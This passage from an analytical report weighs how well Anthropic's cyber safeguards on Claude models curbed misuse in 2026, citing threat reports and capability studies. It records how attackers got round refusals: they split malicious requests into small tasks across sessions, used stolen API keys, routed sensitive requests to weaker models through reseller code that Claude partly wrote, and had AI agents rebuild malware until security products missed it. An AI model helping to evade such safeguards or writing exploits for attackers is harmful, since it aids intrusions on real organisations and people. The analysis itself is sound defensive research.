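The strict rules for the top tier are easy to justify because a mistake there could affect a power grid. The case for excluding individuals from Red Team Access is weaker. A firm can qualify with one recent CVE credit, while a person with a long record of responsible reports has no way to qualify. Accepting the same evidence from individuals, with the same identity check and monitoring, would remove much of this disparity.

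## What the evidence shows about misuse

No public figures establish whether Anthropic's cyber safeguards reduced the harm people do with Claude. The best available evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from two months before it announced its cyber probes until after the release of Fable 5. During those months, spies, criminals and one political activist used Claude to break into many organisations. Anthropic's strictest safeguards also seem to have driven some people away, though often only to a less protected model.

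### Two campaigns that used Claude

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and defence companies. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations. The spies copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic did not disclose how long the campaign lasted.

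The group used AI at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most worrying use was to evade security software. Attackers normally have to spend time rewriting a malicious program once defenders learn to recognise it. Here, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's programs and, if so, rebuilt them until they escaped detection. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

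Several criminals carried out the second campaign, GTG-50014. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They usually got in with stolen or exposed logins. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. The group took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider.

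Another affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The affiliates also stole victims' API keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives a criminal free computing power, hides the attack among the owner's legitimate requests, and can be sold. Anthropic stressed that the affiliates had taken the keys from its customers and had not broken into its own systems.

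Stolen keys weaken some safeguards more than others. Banning the thief's own account doesn't stop the thief from using a victim's key, and a summary of the victim's account would mix the thief's requests with the owner's. A probe scores the conversation itself, so in principle an attack should get the same score whoever owns the key. Anthropic did not report whether its probes flagged any of this traffic.

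### What the cases reveal about the February safeguards

Anthropic did not mention probes in the threat report. In its main account of the hacking cases, it also did not explain what first alerted it to each operation or how long the misuse had gone on by then. It identified the models only as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and "Opus" could mean Opus 4.6, an earlier version, or a later one up to Opus 5. Readers therefore cannot tell which cases came after the February safeguards, or compare them with earlier ones.

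The few durations it did give are not reassuring. The affiliates used their stolen key for three weeks. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had Claude search network appliances for flaws around the clock, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These are not detection times, since Anthropic may have noticed an operation before it ended, but all of them are longer than the two weeks Anthropic took to detect the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

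The activist's campaign is the most relevant to the February plan because Anthropic dated it to the spring of 2026, when the probes already existed and blocking was beginning. Working alone, the activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. Claude helped write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four of the victims' sites.

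The rules Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April called for blocking exploit development. The activist may have used an older model, worked before the blocks took effect, or got past them. Anthropic did not give enough detail to show which happened, but whatever safeguards were in place did not stop the campaign in time.

Anthropic wrote that the attacks used familiar methods, namely stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and that AI had mainly made the labour cheaper. Most of the misuse did not depend on new flaws, whereas the February plan responded to Opus 4.6's skill at finding zero-days. When an attacker already has a valid login and asks Claude to copy a database, there is no exploit writing for a probe to detect. Anthropic also blocks mass theft of data, but one step of a theft can look like a routine backup.

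Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but that its safeguards were less consistent once the developer divided the work into small tasks across several sessions. The attackers of 2025 had used the same method.

Anthropic named Opus 4.6 only in its account of distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before it released GLM 5.3. It tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They mainly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers.

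Zhipu's employees had a strong interest in judging the safeguards correctly, so their choice is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was less protected than Fable in the summer of 2026. It does not show how well protected Opus 4.6 was. It also suggests that strict safeguards on a new model are less effective at preventing misuse while Anthropic still sells an older model with weaker ones.

### Why Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos

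Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It treated Zhipu's attempt separately, as distillation. The sentence reporting no malicious activity also mentioned safeguards that "greatly reduce" the ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, which suggests that the safeguards worked. They may have prevented misuse, but there are other explanations for the finding.

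Restricted access is a better safeguard for Mythos Preview than the probes, because the probes did not block anything. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Because of the suspension in June, the public had been able to use Fable for only about 65 days by the end of August. The threat report covers about 274 days, and its main section on hacking describes six groups. If cases arose at a steady rate, 65 days would produce one or two, even if every group had used Fable. If only a third had, the expected number would be about 0.5, and finding none would not be surprising.

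This calculation applies only to the published cases. If Anthropic meant that it had found no hacking on Fable in any of its investigations, the absence is stronger evidence, but the company did not say how many investigations it had conducted.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since an attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards triggers no flag for investigators. A hacker who started with Fable might appear in Anthropic's records as an Opus user, because Opus 4.8 usually answered the requests that Fable's classifier flagged. The company did not explain how it would count such a case.

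Most of the evidence that safeguards made a difference comes from areas other than hacking. Zhipu abandoned Fable, and Anthropic reported that its biological safeguards had confined a researcher working on bird flu to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weaker models. Fable's safeguards probably discouraged some hackers in the same way, but the model's short time on the market is enough to explain why Anthropic found no hackers.

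### Why a list of disrupted cases gives no detection rate

Anthropic knows how many hacking operations it has detected, but nobody knows how many took place, so its detection rate is unknown. Suppose it detected 20 operations in a year. That would be 80 per cent of the total if attackers ran 25, but 1 per cent if they ran 2,000.

Changes in the number of disrupted operations over time are just as ambiguous. An increase might be due to more attackers or better detection, and a decrease might be due to safeguards deterring people or attackers learning to hide.

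Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" cases to publish, so they are not representative even of the misuse it detected. Martin also noted that the company had not given broader figures on the scale of misuse. Such figures would help, although a total of detected cases would not show how much misuse went undetected.

A company can estimate a detection rate by staging attacks itself and counting how many its safeguards flag, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 with 410 attempts to exploit known browser flaws. But real attackers may try things the testers did not think of.

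Anthropic could also estimate the total number of operations by comparing two independent sources, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose Anthropic's own systems detect 40 operations, and outside investigators report 20, of which Anthropic had already detected 10. Anthropic caught half of the outsiders' cases, so it may catch about half of all cases, which would put the total near 80. This estimate is reliable only if the cases outsiders find are as easy for Anthropic to detect as the rest. Anthropic has some of the data for this. In its account of influence operations, it said that a tip from outside investigators led it to one network and a tip from OpenAI led it to another. It did not publish a count, and it said less about how it had found the hackers.

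Wider statistics on cyberattacks cannot isolate the effect of Anthropic's safeguards, because they cover every AI model and every kind of attacker. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Later that month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

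It would be unfair to treat a long list of cases as proof that Claude is poorly protected, because a rival that never looked for misuse would have nothing to report. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these operations only because Anthropic investigated them. He also warned, as Martin reported, that companies will stop publishing such cases unless someone rewards or requires it.

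### The argument that attackers will go elsewhere

Attackers could switch to other models, so the number of attacks might not fall even if misuse of Claude did. Josh Bressers raised this objection in February, and Tim Becker raised it in April, according to PiunikaWeb. In *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, Bressers added that open models were "becoming pretty good". He had just tried a new Qwen coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

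Their argument is strongest when it points out that switching models is often harder for defenders than for attackers. An attacker needs only one capable model without effective safeguards, and can move to it in an afternoon. A defender often cannot switch, because an employer may have approved only one AI supplier, or a client's contract may forbid sending code to anyone else. A block may therefore make a defender lose a job while delaying an attacker by only an afternoon. Serious attackers have used Claude, but this does not refute the argument, since they might have used it only because it was convenient and might lose little by leaving.

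A case from Anthropic's account of biological misuse shows how easily users can switch from Claude to more permissive models for sensitive requests. A reseller gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers wrote software that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models, and a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Hackers could use the same kind of software to send their sensitive requests to other models.

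The NCSC's findings also give the argument some support. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through the steps of an attack. Developers originally made these frameworks to test defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost and greater speed of attacks largely to the frameworks' wide availability, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

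The first part of that phrase fits Bressers and Becker well. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor the user or block a request. But the agency's finding does not establish that safeguards led attackers to choose these models, because a low price would attract them anyway.

The second part of the phrase counts against Becker. Resellers provide access to models that run on an AI company's own servers, where the company's safeguards still apply. If open models were good enough for every purpose, fewer attackers would need resellers. Price may also explain some of the demand, since running a large open model requires expensive hardware and using a stolen key doesn't, but it does not explain why the Russian-speaking criminal went to such lengths to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

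GTG-10007 also came close to revealing a zero-day to Anthropic, which Becker thought no sophisticated attacker would do. The group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and tested them in its own lab. Two of its members were undergraduates, so Becker could reply that the group was not sophisticated. But it also produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and one of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

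### How much attackers lose by switching

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. That places the closed models used for comparison in late March or April, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February.

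By October, then, attackers could probably download a model that was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and had no probes or blocks. If so, the safeguards on Opus 4.6 could keep that level of ability from attackers for about eight months at most, and for less time if another company's model was easier to misuse.

The size of the gap depends on what is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models in general ability. The October estimate of the cyber gap was about twice as long, but it used a different score, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the cyber gap shrank. Open models may be further behind in hacking than in other work.

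*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a November test in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but not yet sent them to users. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim.

In the nearest comparison for Claude, a June study by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.6 with its safeguards off built one exploit from 18 Firefox patches. The newer Opus 4.8 built two. GLM 5.3 may therefore have overtaken both at this kind of work, though the tests differed. Xiao and colleagues tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine and counted exploited patches, while Lee counted browser releases.

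Xiao and colleagues also tested Windows, which is harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. They gave the models 21 patched flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, along with the compiled files from before and after each fix. The first goal was to make the old version crash, which proves that the model has located the flaw. The second was to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

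| Result with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws that the model could trigger, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws that it could exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws that it could trigger, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws that it could exploit fully | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly similar in their ability to trigger flaws but differed greatly in their ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. It wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received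 the patch.

These results suggest that an attacker would lose little without Opus 4.8's help with exploits, and by November could get similar or better help from an open model. Losing access to a model as strong as Mythos Preview would be a much bigger setback. Bressers and Becker's argument is therefore persuasive for Anthropic's older models but weaker for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos Preview's successor.

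That advantage is temporary. If open models stay six to seven months behind, then by December 2026 or January 2027 attackers will be able to download one as capable as Fable 5 was at its release. Until then, safeguards on the strongest models give defenders time to fix their software.

There are two reasons to think blocking matters more than these comparisons imply. First, laboratory tests may understate what determined people can get from a model. GTG-10007 developed its appliance exploits with generally available Claude models. The appliances may have been easier targets than Firefox or Windows, but the group had also built its own tools and a growing library of notes on earlier flaws, whereas Xiao and colleagues gave their models a few basic tools and three attempts at each task.

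Open models improve partly by copying closed ones. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude's reasoning, some of it from Opus 4.6, into several versions of Qwen, the model family that had impressed Bressers. A model trained this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic may have slowed Zhipu slightly by frustrating its attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Zhipu found other models to copy, and its GLM 5.3 still became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

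The number of people the blocks stop is a poor measure of the harm they prevent. Becker was probably right that most of those people are defenders, since attackers are so rare among Claude's users. But one activist broke into at least 14 organisations and took about 140,000 records from a single campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions.
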